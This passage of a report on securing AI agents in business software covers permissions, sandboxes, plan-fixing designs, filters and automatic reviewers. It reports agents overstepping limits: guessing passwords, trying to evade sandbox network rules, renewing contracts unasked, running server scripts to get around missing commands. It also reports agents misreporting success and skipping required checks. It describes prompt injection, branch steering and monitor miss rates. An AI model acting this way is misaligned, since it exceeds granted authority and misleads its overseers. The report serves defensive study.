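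Permissions can also be too coarse. An ordinary role in an accounting system sets which functions an account can use, but it seldom restricts an agent to the one supplier whose invoice it is processing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company should limit which tools an agent can see, check that the current step needs them, and restrict which recipients and amounts the agent can enter, how much data it gets back, and how much authority it can pass to another agent.

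Writing narrower rules takes work, and it isn't obvious who should do it. The developer of a conventional program knows what access it needs. But an agent gets its task in ordinary words from a user who may know nothing about security, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out. Rules that are too tight also block legitimate work, such as entering a credit note.

Agents aren't good at choosing their own permissions, so an administrator should set them somewhere the agent can't change them, even though this takes more work. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) found that a screen's layout can lead an agent to grant more access than its task needs. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that when agents that operate phones answered permission pop-ups, their decisions depended on who was asking and on the task, and differed greatly between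 models.

Microsoft sells tools for controlling agents' access as part of Entra, its service for managing companies' logins. Every agent in Entra Agent ID needs a human sponsor, and the company gets a notice when the sponsor leaves or changes jobs. According to Microsoft, permissions come in packages that somebody approves and that expire. But an old accounting program with its own list of users may not recognise an Entra identity. The furniture maker would then have to create an ordinary user account for the agent and remember to close it.

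### What the software sees when an agent clicks

Permissions work less well for an agent that uses the screen than for one that uses an API, because a click has no named recipient or amount for a program to check. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is at that spot on the screen.

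The go-between program that performs the click can't determine from the coordinates whether it will open a search box or release a payment. The accounting system can identify the button, but the click appears to come from an ordinary user with permission to press it. If one permission covers both preparing and releasing payments, the furniture maker can't let its agent do step 5 without also letting it do step 6. Only the accounting software's developer can split that permission.

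On websites, a check can work on the requests that the browser sends to the site. When someone clicks a button, the browser typically sends a request that specifies what should happen. *ceLLMate* (2025), a research system, intercepts these requests and compares them with a policy for the task, regardless of which click or keystroke produced them. Somebody has to work out what each site's requests mean and write the policies. The approach also doesn't carry over easily to desktop programs, where Foerster and colleagues see no equivalent layer to intercept.

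### Passwords the model never sees

An agent that logs in by itself needs a password, but it can be tricked into repeating any password it has read. The clerk saves the login for a particular website or program in Copilot Studio, which fills it in when a sign-in prompt appears. Microsoft says the model is never exposed to the credentials. Text planted in an invoice therefore can't make the agent reveal the accounting password.

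An agent that never sees a password can still be made to misuse the session that the password opened. Once logged in, the agent can do whatever the account permits, so hiding passwords is of limited use without narrow permissions. Hiding a password also doesn't stop an agent from trying others. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

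The simplest way to store passwords requires no preparation, but a company that wants to keep them in its own vault has to set up Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. A more awkward limitation is that automatic filling may not work in Java programs or in programs run remotely through Citrix, according to Microsoft. Some old business software without an API falls into these categories.

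OpenAI recommends going further and replacing permanent passwords with short-lived credentials that each work for one task and one system, so a stolen credential soon stops working. But stopping an agent may not cancel its credentials, and work already under way can continue after they are cancelled. If the furniture maker finds a strange payment, it needs to both stop the run and disable the agent's account.

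### A separate machine

A sandbox is a separate machine or session that limits what the agent can reach. If the sandbox contains only the accounting program and the invoice mailbox, text in an invoice can't get the agent to open the personnel files. OpenAI warns that the go-between program doesn't confine the agent by itself. That program may be running on a machine full of other things.

Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* offers three places for an agent to work:

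| Where the agent runs | What it can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A browser that Microsoft hosts | Websites and built-in Windows programs, but none of the company's internal resources | Not recommended for production use |
| A pool of cloud PCs | Company resources, under the company's own device rules | Still in preview in June 2026 |
| The company's own Windows machine | Whatever the company installs and connects | The company maintains it, and runs wait in a queue |

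The hosted browser is the most isolated, so it can't do the invoice job if the accounting system is internal. A useful sandbox has to let the agent into the system where it can do damage, and a payment released from inside the sandbox is a real payment. But the sandbox does keep a problem in accounting from spreading to the rest of the company.

A sandbox can also stop an agent that tries to get around it. Anthropic saw an early version of Claude Opus 5 try and fail to bypass its sandbox's network restrictions to search the web. Attempts to get around restrictions or safety filters were rare, appearing in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. But a written instruction to stay off the web would have relied on the cooperation of a model that was already trying to search it.

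### Permitted sites and programs

Copilot Studio's list of permitted websites and programs prevents an agent from clicking or typing in anything not on the list, but doesn't prevent the agent from opening it. In Microsoft's example, an agent limited to Microsoft's own website can still open Bing from the browser's search bar, although it can't do anything there. This matters because even opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site.

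A company can limit the damage an agent can do by restricting the machine it runs on. Microsoft recommends setting browser policies to allow only trusted sites and removing programs the agent doesn't need. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that its Entra service can also filter web addresses and restrict uploads and downloads.

For the furniture maker, such a list would keep the agent off an outsider's website and the bank's. But the mailbox has to be on the list, because the invoices arrive there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that as long as a company permits email, planted text can still get an agent to send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. A list of permitted recipients would help, because the agent could then write only to the address in the supplier's record, provided it can't edit that record.

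Lists of permitted web addresses need upkeep. When a supplier moves its invoices to a new portal, the agent stops until somebody adds the address, and at a busy time of year that person will be tempted to allow every address.

### Limits on money and volume

OpenAI advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce the payment threshold. Suppose the furniture maker does let its agent pay small invoices, with a limit of €5,000 per payment and €15,000 per day. Whatever goes wrong, the company can't lose more than €15,000 before the next morning.

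The €5,000 limit would not stop either problem in the invoice example, because the misread amount is €4,810 and the outsider's invoice is for €4,180. If the payment system also accepts only bank accounts that a person has verified, it will block the outsider's invoice, but the supplier will still receive €630 too much. Comparing the amount with the purchase order would catch the overpayment.

A limit on amounts also doesn't restrict what a payment commits the company to. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A conventional program would have stopped because the case wasn't in its rules.

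Volume limits cap how many times an agent can repeat a mistake in one run. If the agent misreads every invoice from one supplier, a limit of 50 entries per run leaves at most 50 to correct instead of 1,000. But a clerk with 200 genuine invoices at the end of the month has to start the agent four times. Low limits also produce more exceptions for people to approve, which tires them. OpenAI advises telling staff which limit stopped a task and what would justify an exception, since people who can't get their work done tend to move to tools with fewer controls.

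### Drafts before changes

Programmers rarely let a coding agent change live software directly. In OpenAI's example, the agent can propose a correction and run the approved tests, but it can't add the correction to the finished product. A company can limit an accounting agent in a similar way by having it save entries as drafts, and it can hold each day's batch of payments until the following morning.

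Staging gives someone time to find an agent's mistake before it causes a loss. Reviewers may still miss the mistake, and studies of reviewers are not encouraging. Some software also can't stage changes, because it saves each one as soon as the user leaves the field and has no draft to discard.

Reversing an agent's actions can't make leaked information secret again. A furniture maker can reverse a ledger entry, for example, but can't retract prices that a competitor has already seen. An agent that summarises customer cases may need approval to send its reply, but OpenAI notes that this approval doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or close other routes by which they could leak.

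### Choosing what to give up

Meta's Agents Rule of Two can help a company decide which of these controls an agent needs. The rule's three properties are untrusted input, sensitive access, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta's examples show that a company can often narrow one of these properties instead of removing it.

Meta suggests limiting an email assistant in one of three ways. It can read only messages from trusted senders, work without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. At the furniture maker, trusting known suppliers would be the weakest choice, since an outsider may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. An agent without real data could be tested but couldn't pay invoices. The remaining option is to have a person check drafts before they are sent, which the vendors also advise.

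An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. Meta describes one that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It has to lose that ability first because it may already have read an outsider's text. After the switch, it can read the ledger, but under the rule it can't change anything there either.

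Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. An agent that follows the rule can still enter the wrong amount, such as €4,810. The rule is a supplement to least privilege.

### Fixing the plan before reading the screen

Even with all these limits, outside text may still mislead the agent. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, aims to prevent that text from choosing the agent's actions. It develops a 2023 idea from Willison, the blogger who coined the term "lethal trifecta", to have one model plan and a different model read the outside text.

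1. The planning model receives the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a complete program for the task before anyone opens the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the amount, a second model reads the invoice and returns a value. This model can't add a step or issue a command.
4. Before a command runs, the interpreter can check where its data came from and whether the company's policy allows that use.

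If the invoice contains an instruction to send the customer list, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that sends one. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way. The reading model can still return a false amount or account number, and the policies in step 4 are meant to limit the resulting harm.

The design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. It works less well when the steps depend on what the documents say, as in the purchase-order task where a manager changed the rules in the team chat. The planner can't read the chat, and giving it access could let an outsider who got into the chat dictate the plan.

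Foerster and colleagues made this design work for computer use, even though an agent normally chooses each click by looking at the screen. Their planner writes a program in advance, with a branch for every situation it can foresee. When the program runs, it checks the screen against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible" and takes the matching branch. A second model locates each button when it needs to be clicked. On average, these plans were 213 lines long and called tools 41 times, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on an earlier benchmark where agents used named commands. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never needed.

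The team tested the design on OSWorld, the benchmark of short desktop tasks. The tasks in each row below appear to be those that the model had solved without protection, so the percentages show how much of its ability survived:

| Model operating the screen | Tasks | Solved in a single attempt | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 (small, open) | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
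| OpenCUA (small, open) | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the last column. Single-attempt performance is a better measure for bookkeeping, because a failed attempt may already have changed the books. On a single attempt, the protected agent retained only 28% of Claude's performance.

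Some of this loss may be temporary, because results depended mainly on the planner, and the best one tested, GPT-5, is several generations old. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one, which is a bearable increase. A variant based on Microsoft's Fides, which consults the planner again at every step without showing it the screen, used 29.6 times as many.

In return, the company gets a guarantee that text on the screen can't add an action to the plan, rather than a lower rate of successful attacks. But an attacker can still deceive the model that looks at the screen into taking a branch the planner meant for a different situation, which might lead the agent to the wrong website, for example. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and neither of the two extra checks they tried stopped it reliably. Misusing a plan for something as specific as a transfer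 of funds should be harder, because the attacker would have to coordinate several deceptions.

The screen version also lacks CaMeL's policies on data. The team left them out of its tests, and they would be difficult to apply because a click has no fixed meaning to check. This is a serious gap for the furniture maker. If the plan is to copy the account number from the invoice into the payment form, the agent will enter an outsider's account number even without a planted instruction.

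A person can also inspect a fixed plan before it runs. The furniture maker's clerk is unlikely to read 213 lines of code, but a specialist could approve a plan once for a job that repeats every day.

### Training and filters

Most of the protection in today's products comes from training and classifiers, models that label material as safe or suspicious. In the invoice example, the incoming check in Anthropic's auto mode might flag the planted text, and the outgoing check might block the payment.

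Anthropic says the two layers fail independently. If each missed one attack in 20, only one in 400 would then get past both. But an attacker who has studied the product can look for text that defeats both at once, so the real rate could be much higher. If an agent lacks permission to release payments, the accounting system will block every attempt, whereas a classifier may let one through after many tries. The very low success rates for attacks in Anthropic's browser tests are a good reason to use these defences, but not to replace a payment limit with them.

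Some filters work much better than others. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested three from the research literature on GPT-5.4 mini. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 82.1% of cases. A filter that tries to find and delete the planted passage made no difference. One that blocks suspicious documents cut the rate to 64.3%. One that rewrites documents cut it to 32.1%, but the model's success rate on its task fell from 98% to 88%.

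One defence turns outside text into an image before the model reads it. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples, so they tend to treat words in an image as something to describe rather than obey. The six models tested were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow a text instruction as a conflicting one in an image.

To find the limits of the method, the team combined two automatic attackers with 144 hours of work by seven human experts. The table shows the share of cases on banking tasks in which any of the attacks succeeded:

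| Model | Outside material as text | Outside material as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The method made Claude Haiku much more robust, hardly helped the two models that were already fairly robust, and did almost nothing for Gemini Flash Lite. It lowered task success by about one or two points in customer-service work, but by 9 or 10 points for two of three models on programming tasks, where one misread character can spoil the result. A misread character in an invoice or account number can do the same.

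The method doesn't protect computer-use agents, according to Zhang and colleagues, because a screenshot is already an image and there is nothing left to convert. When they trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 points. They expect training for work on graphical interfaces to have a similar effect, which may make agents more likely to follow instructions that appear on screen.

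### What a company can buy

| Control | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate account with limited permissions | Ordinary business software; Microsoft's Agent ID adds sponsors and expiry dates and was first offered as a preview |
| Stored passwords and permitted lists | On sale in Copilot Studio |
| Separate machine | The company's own machine; Microsoft's hosted browser and cloud PCs were in preview in June |
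| Payment limits and drafts | Many accounting systems and banks |
| Trained resistance, with checks on input and actions | On sale, for example in Anthropic's Cowork |
| Checks on the meaning of web requests | Research (*ceLLMate*) |
| A plan fixed before the agent sees the screen | Research, with public code (Foerster and colleagues) |
| Outside text converted to images | Research (Zhang and colleagues) |

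Many of the controls on sale predate AI agents, and the furniture maker may already own several. Permissions designed for agents are less mature. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that current agents manage privileges crudely and that fine-grained control is uncommon. The protected planner is still a research prototype. It fails at most of the tasks the ordinary agent can do, so an accounts department would be unlikely to accept it. For now, a company that wants a firm guarantee about payments has to get it from the accounting system or the bank.

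## What makes an agent's work more dependable and easier to check?

Agents that send commands finish about as many short business tasks as agents that click through a browser. They usually cost much less, and their work is easier to check. But they aren't always more consistent, so a company still has to compare their results with records the agents didn't write.

### Commands instead of clicks

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on the same tasks with different ways of operating the software. The 729 tasks came from ServiceNow, which runs service desks, GitLab, where programmers manage software projects, and ERPNext, an open-source system for accounting, purchasing and stock. One agent worked in a browser. Another chose from a set of ready-made commands, most of them narrow, such as "create incident". A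 third had a terminal, a window for typed commands, where it wrote its own requests to each system's API. The team also tested two of the models with a single general command that could send any API request.

The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task:

| Model | Command catalogue | Browser | Terminal | One general command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
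| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not tested |

For three of the four models, scores in the browser and the terminal were within about a point of each other. Using the terminal cost 13% to 44% as much as using the browser, mainly because a browser agent has to process a description or picture of the page at every step. On ERPNext, the system most like the furniture maker's, Opus scored somewhat higher in the browser (81.6% against 76.8%) but cost nine times as much to run there.

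The catalogues did badly because they were incomplete. ServiceNow's had 83 commands, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something that none of them could do. ERPNext's had only seven, but they could create, read or update any kind of record, and agents did much better with them. This is a problem for a company that wants narrow commands because they are easier to control. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent worked around the missing commands by writing a script and running it on the server with the full rights of its account. Restricting an agent's commands therefore doesn't replace limiting its account's rights.

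Using commands didn't make the agents consistent either. Each type of ServiceNow task came in ten versions with different records and values. With Opus, the terminal agent got all ten right for 40.6% of the task types and the browser agent for 48.4%. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent did much better than the browser agent, at 45.5% compared with 15.2%.

The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three systems, though they have published their tasks and code. Most of the tasks take only a few API requests in a single system, so the results don't show how well either route would work on a task like the 493-step expense claim.

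### Interfaces built for agents

Many desktop programs have commands that programmers can use, but an agent may spend much of its effort finding the right one. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) presents ANIS, a system that builds a more convenient set of commands. ANIS explores an installed program, tries its operations and keeps those whose effects remain after the file is saved and reopened. Where it can, it pairs each command that changes something with one that reads the result.

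On 368 tasks in eight programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 68.5% of the time with the programs' own commands and 74.5% with ANIS, and it used about a quarter as many tokens with ANIS. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, which is a looser standard than bookkeeping requires. None of the programs was a business system, although one was a spreadsheet. When the researchers told the agent not to use the commands for reading results, success with the basic version of ANIS fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, which suggests that an agent does better when it can see what it has changed.

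In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one agent study another's attempts at practice tasks and write a library of commands for that agent to use. Both agents ran on the same small open model, Qwen3.8-27B. In one test, an agent tried to crop a video by clicking through the editing program and ran out of steps after 87 minutes. With a library, it wrote the edit as a project file and produced the video with a single command.

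With the final library, Qwen3.8-27B's strict completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0* rose from 5.6% to 25.9%, at about $1.30 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 20.6% at $72. But more than half of Qwen's gain seems to come from letting it run code directly. On the 92 tasks not used to choose the library, Qwen completed 15 without any library and 22 with the final one. The library also helped a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but it completed only two more tasks.

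### What still needs a screen

Some systems have no API, and others have one that doesn't cover everything. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. Browser agents succeeded at this 95% of the time, while terminal agents never did. ServiceNow's drag-and-drop editor for designing workflows has no public API equivalent. Both kinds of agents succeeded less than 40% of the time at reading figures off dashboard charts.

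An agent can also use both the terminal and the browser. With Opus, such an agent completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks, more than with either alone. Having both didn't improve results with Sonnet, because the agent used the browser for 82% of its actions, including long jobs that needed only a few API requests. Bechard and colleagues recommend starting with the API and using the browser only for the kinds of task that need it.

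Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) objects that bypassing the software's screens can have unexpected side effects, because the designers didn't intend it. The company is developing agents that use screens, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the worry is reasonable. For example, switching on ERPNext's "so_required" setting allows invoices without a sales order, although the name suggests that it makes one compulsory. A person using the form would presumably see a clearer label.

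Using an API doesn't remove the risk of prompt injection, as the flaws in Copilot and Agentforce showed. If the agent must read a supplier's message to do its job, the message can still mislead it. Bechard and colleagues didn't test their agents against attacks.

### Scripts for the routine part

A company can also give the model less to do. In the invoice job, an ordinary script could open the mailbox, find the order and save the draft the same way every time. The model would just read the invoice and return the supplier, amount and dates, doing more only when an invoice didn't fit this routine.

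Bloomberg divides the work this way when updating old software. According to *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026), fixed code sorts the jobs, gathers the background material and checks the results. The model makes the change, repairs it if a check fails and writes a description. One tool has about 4,300 lines of ordinary code and only 230 that deal with the model, plus extensive written instructions.

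Microsoft's network operations team goes further and turns the agent's successful work into scripts. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes how this works in a system that handles tens of thousands of incidents a month:

1. An agent investigates a new kind of problem. It can read freely but needs a person's approval to change anything.
2. After at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the system can fix the steps and leave the model only to interpret or classify information.
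3. After at least 50 more successful runs, rules can replace the model altogether, once a person has reviewed them.
4. If the script later fails, the system goes back to using the model.

Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% used a model only at particular steps. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik, who works on the system, notes that the results come from one organisation and not from a controlled comparison.

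Instead of approving each run, someone can read the finished rules once and test them. That review matters because the system made unnecessary repairs, at a rate Malik gives only as under 5%, and a similar rate of unnecessary payments would be alarming. Fifty runs without a failure would also be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

The fallback works best when a script fails visibly. In Malik's example, a software update changed the format of a device's output, and the script could no longer read it. But if a supplier swapped the positions of its customer number and invoice number, a script might copy the wrong one without reporting an error.

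Similar designs exist for work on screens. *AutoRPA* (2026) has a model write a script from an agent's successful runs. If the script breaks during testing, the agent finishes the task and the model uses that run to repair the script. Little independent evidence shows how such designs compare in business. For example, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) found no earlier experiments comparing scripts with agents in real healthcare processes.

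Fixed steps also don't guarantee that the agent has picked the right procedure, as *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) points out. For example, an agent might correctly follow every step for crediting a supplier when it should be processing a bill from that supplier.

### Comparing the invoice with other records

Suppose the furniture maker ordered 20 cubic metres of timber at €190 each. That comes to €3,800, and 10% tax brings the total to €4,180. Ordinary software can check this arithmetic. If the agent has read the total as €4,810, the figures don't add up and the run stops.

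The software can then compare the invoice with the order and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. If only 19 cubic metres arrived, the company owes €3,971, and somebody should talk to the supplier before paying.

After the agent saves the draft, the software should fetch the entry from the ledger and compare it with the invoice data. This read-back catches typing errors and entries that were never saved, but it works only if the comparison is independent of the agent's own reading of the invoice. An agent that misread the amount as €4,810 will find €4,810 in the ledger and report success. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which an agent reported that it had finished even though the saved file was wrong. In 416 of them, the agent had read its result back from the file.

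The checks cover different mistakes:

| What went wrong | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads the total | Net amount plus tax against the total |
| The agent reads the amount correctly but types it wrongly | Saved entry against the invoice data |
| The supplier bills for timber that never arrived | Invoice against the goods receipt |
| The agent enters the invoice twice | Invoice number against earlier entries |
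| An outsider copies a real order onto a false invoice | Bank account against the supplier's stored details |
| The agent books the timber as office supplies | None of these |

The check for duplicates is easy to forget. In one ServiceNow test, an agent created two records when the task required one, and it still passed because the scoring program checked only for a matching record.

When records disagree, the agent should stop and pass the case to a person. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes agent designs for smaller companies, describes an invoice agent that flags the mismatch and drafts a note about it but can't change the supplier's stored details. The furniture maker should also prevent its agent from editing the order and the goods receipt, because an agent that can edit those records can erase a mismatch.

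Companies usually allow small differences, and *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an invoice-matching agent that accounts for such tolerances. A 2% tolerance would save the clerk from investigating differences of a few cents, but it would let through an overcharge of up to €83 on this invoice.

In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) tested checks of this kind on 100 business documents, mostly invoices, from a system already in use. A model reading the files directly got every required field right in 60% of them. Adding separate steps to sort the documents and work out their layout raised this to 90%, automatic checks to 92.5%, and human correction to 98.5%. At that rate, about 15 in every 1,000 documents would still contain a mistake. A reviewer spent about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with two minutes to process one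 by hand. The test was small, and Gosmar works for the company behind the system.

An invoice can also pass every comparison and still break the company's rules. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent handles an invoice for $45,000 that matches its order. Company policy requires the purchasing department to review anything over $25,000, but the agent's written procedure is out of date and doesn't require a review at that amount. The agent reads in the supplier's record that a review is needed, but carries on.

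### What a recording can show

A reviewer with the full log of that run can see that the agent read the supplier's record and that the record required a review, but the procedure had no instruction to act on it. She would then correct the procedure, which prevents the same error on all later invoices.

Reviewers can also use records of an agent's steps to find work it skipped. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a procedure similar to the identity checks that banks run on customers. Between 31% and 49% of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the required checking tools, which a reviewer couldn't have known from the answers alone. Every model followed the procedure more closely when it received one step at a time.

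For agents that use a screen, Microsoft offers session replay, which lets a clerk check the screenshot of an invoice to see whether the agent misread the amount or typed it wrongly. The record also lists the websites, programs and stored logins that the agent used. In IBM's recruitment pilot, Shlomov and colleagues describe a log of the agent's steps, the values it was working with and each change of plan, which helped the team recover when a run failed halfway.

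A replay made from screenshots misses any message that appears and disappears between two of them. Clicks are also hard to interpret. Bechard and colleagues searched their agents' records for changes that nobody had requested, but had to leave out the browser agent because a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as one that opens a menu. They could check the terminal agent because it uses commands. It tried to change something in nine of the 465 tasks that asked only for information. One task asked for an access token, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead of reading it.

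Even a complete record of the agent's commands and the system's replies may differ from what the system finally stored. One change can trigger others, as when posting an invoice updates the stock and the tax report. The reviewer needs the accounting system's own history to see these further changes, and that history is much more useful if the agent has a separate account.

### Automatic reviewers

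Nobody can replay every agent run, so vendors now use models to review actions before the agent takes them. The reviewing model allows routine actions and blocks those that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, the agent can look for a safer way or ask the user. The published error rates for this kind of review come mainly from coding agents.

OpenAI's version is called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions in an illustration based on the company's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no approval. Auto-review allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer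 all 720 requests.

In tests with invented cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped on its own initiative. It also stopped 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three serious categories. That second figure drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI considers many of the missed cases minor. The company says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and doesn't monitor what the agent does inside the sandbox.

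Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. After outside testing, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

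Auto mode was much better than paid testers at stopping dangerous commands, and some evidence from real work also favors it. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's reviewer may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have involved different work and a model graded the sessions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

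If the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate applied to a company with 500 agent actions a day, ten of them bad, the reviewer would miss about two bad actions and block about two good ones. A person would have far fewer requests to handle. But these reviewers look for actions that are dangerous or unauthorised. Entering an invoice for €4,810 is neither dangerous nor unauthorised, since the clerk asked the agent to enter invoices, so the comparison with the order has to catch that mistake.

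A company also needs to know what its automatic reviewer misses. Some teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* have a model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts check the answers with low ratings, plus a random sample of those with high ratings. The furniture maker's clerk could do the same by checking every flagged invoice and five others picked at random each day. If she checked only the flagged ones, she would never see the mistakes the reviewer missed.
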